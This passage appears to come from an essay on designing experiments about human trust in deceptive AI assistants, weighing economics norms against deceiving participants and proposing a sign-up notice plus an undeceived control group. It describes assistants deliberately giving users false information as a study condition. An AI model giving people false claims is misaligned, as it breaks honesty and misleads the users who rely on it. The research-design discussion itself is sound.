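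Researchers can measure the damage that deception does to later studies. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, an economics study, deliberately deceived some participants, told them so and then followed them into further research. The same design would work for AI. People who had used a compromised assistant and learned the truth could later play the buying game with accurate instructions, alongside people who had used a normal assistant. Asking both groups what share of agents they thought were paid would show whether the first group had stopped believing the experimenter. If it had, its refusals to buy would reflect distrust of the instructions, even though they would look like undertrust of the agent.

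It is less clear how well a ban on deception works online. *Experimental methods revisiting* discusses whether rules that economists made for the laboratory should apply there at all. An economics department can keep deception out of its own laboratory, but people on a recruitment website may take part in both psychologists' deceptive studies and economists' honest ones, so one economist's honesty does little to protect other economists from participants' distrust. On the other hand, people who take part in hundreds of studies have many more chances to learn distrust.

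For experiments on deceptive assistants, a reasonable compromise is to tell participants at sign-up that the assistant will give false information in some sessions, but not in which ones. The experimenter tells no lies, and participants can still concentrate on their task. The notice will make some people more suspicious, but the experimenter can measure this effect by adding a separate group that gets no notice and isn't deceived, because its assistant makes only true claims. If that group accepts 90% of the claims, and people who saw the notice accept only 80% of the same true claims, the notice has reduced justified trust by 10 percentage points.
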